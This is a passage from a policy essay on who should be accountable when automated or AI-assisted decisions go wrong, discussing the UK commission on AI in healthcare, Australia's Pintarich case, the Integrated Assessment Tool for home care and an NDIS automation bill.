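The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published its recommendations on 10 September, and the government is due to respond separately. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the commission proposed separate responsibilities for manufacturers, providers, professionals and regulators. It said contracts should record which risk controls the buyer and the seller have each promised, so that frontline staff aren't "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities".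 It also asked the health department to bring organisations together to make sure patients who receive substandard care have access to redress.

Henrietta Hughes, the commission's deputy chair, said patients wanted clear accountability when things go wrong and that the recommendations deliver it, according to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). The recommendations clarify who should do what to prevent harm, but they are much less clear about who should pay afterwards. The redress proposal is for people whose care fell below a reasonable standard, and Amin's first patient may not be one of them.

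### Who has decided when an official must accept the result?

Amin could at least disagree with her software. Many public officials can't, which makes it hard to say who made the decision at all.

In the leading Australian case, *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the tax office wrote to a man who owed tax and interest, agreeing to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000. He paid it, but the office then told him that he still owed interest. An officer had entered some details into a template and a computer had generated the letter, but nobody had decided to waive the remaining interest.

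Two of the three judges ruled for the tax office. They held that a decision normally requires someone to reach a conclusion by a mental process and express it in an outward act. The letter was an outward act, but no one had reached a conclusion. The third judge, Duncan Kerr, dissented. He thought the law's idea of a decision had to change as agencies automated their work, and that people should be able to rely on what an agency tells them.

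The majority's rule protects an agency from its computer's mistakes but disadvantages someone who believed the letter. It could also make a fully automated refusal harder to challenge, because Australia's main statute on judicial review applies to decisions, and an automated refusal may not count as one. Parliament can avoid this by passing a law that treats the computer's result as an official's decision, and has done so for several agencies. The person affected then has a decision to challenge, but the official treated as having made it may never have seen the case.

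Under Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), the delegate who signs a home-care decision is legally the person who made it, but the government determines the level through the Rules the delegate must follow.

Officials and critics have disagreed about what causes the tool's errors. When newspapers reported complaints about it, the health department replied that the algorithm "relies on assessors documenting their advice in the IAT first". The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* interpreted this as blaming assessors for any wrong result. In the quoted statement, the department drew attention to the one part of the process that assessors control, but did not blame them for every wrong result. Monique Ryan, an independent MP, responded that the output can be "entirely wrong" even when the assessor's input is right.

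Both explanations could be true of different cases, and it is possible to tell them apart:

| What a check finds | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|
| The assessor entered a wrong answer | The assessor, and the organisation that trained and supervised her |
| The answers are right, but the software miscalculated | The department and whoever built the software |
| The answers and the calculation are right, but the level is too low | The minister and officials responsible for the Rules and the formula |

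As long as part of the formula stays secret, outsiders can't tell a programming error from a bad rule, and the department can more easily blame the assessor.

A 2026 bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for disabled Australians, would extend automation to another large programme. The majority of a Senate committee recommended passing it, according to Ability News' *The Senate's Preliminary NDIS Report*. The Greens wanted the bill withdrawn and human oversight required for automation. Senator David Pocock noted that the government had accepted the Robodebt commission's recommendations on automated decisions, but said the committee had received no evidence that the safeguards were in place.

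Human oversight matters most for evaluative judgements, which require an official to weigh things up rather than check a fact. Software can check whether an invoice matches a person's plan. But the scheme's central test is whether support is "reasonable and necessary", and no calculation can settle whether a weekly trip to the swimming pool is necessary for a young man who otherwise never leaves home. A law that treated the software's answer as an official's judgement would make the decision valid even though no one had assessed the person's case.

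The bill would also let the minister cut funding for whole groups of supports, and people couldn't have those cuts reviewed on their merits. They would depend mainly on Parliament to hold the minister to account.

### Is responsibility without power ever fair?

Blaming someone for a result she couldn't change is unfair, and it gives the people who could have changed the result less reason to try.

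One objection is that the law often makes people pay for harm they couldn't control. An employer pays for a nurse's negligence even if it trained her well, and a manufacturer may pay for a defect that no reasonable inspection would have found. Paying compensation doesn't have to mean accepting blame. It can be fair because the employer chose to run the hospital and the manufacturer chose to sell the product, and both can insure themselves and spread the cost. But an assessor can't raise her prices to cover the risk of a bad formula.

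Another worry is that staff will stop caring if they aren't responsible for the result, but the assessor can still be answerable for the parts of the process she controls. These include asking about the person's bad days as well as the good ones, writing down what she saw, and telling the person how to ask for a review. She may also have a duty to speak up when the tool keeps getting cases wrong. That duty is fair only if someone with the power to act will read her objection and she won't risk her job by raising it.

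Amin's situation is less clear, because she had the power to override. If she had 30 seconds per patient, she had little chance to use it. A hospital could find out how many errors its reviewers usually catch by planting some as a test. If competent doctors in her department caught only three in ten of the planted errors, it would be hard to single her out for missing one, and the managers who set the workload would have more to explain.

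A minister has more to answer for than the delegate who signed the letter because he can change the rule that gave a person too little care, even though he may never have heard of that person. To help hold him to account, the department could let assessors record when and why they disagree with a care level, even though they cannot change it. It could then publish the number of disagreements each quarter, and the minister would have to explain to Parliament why the rule should stay.
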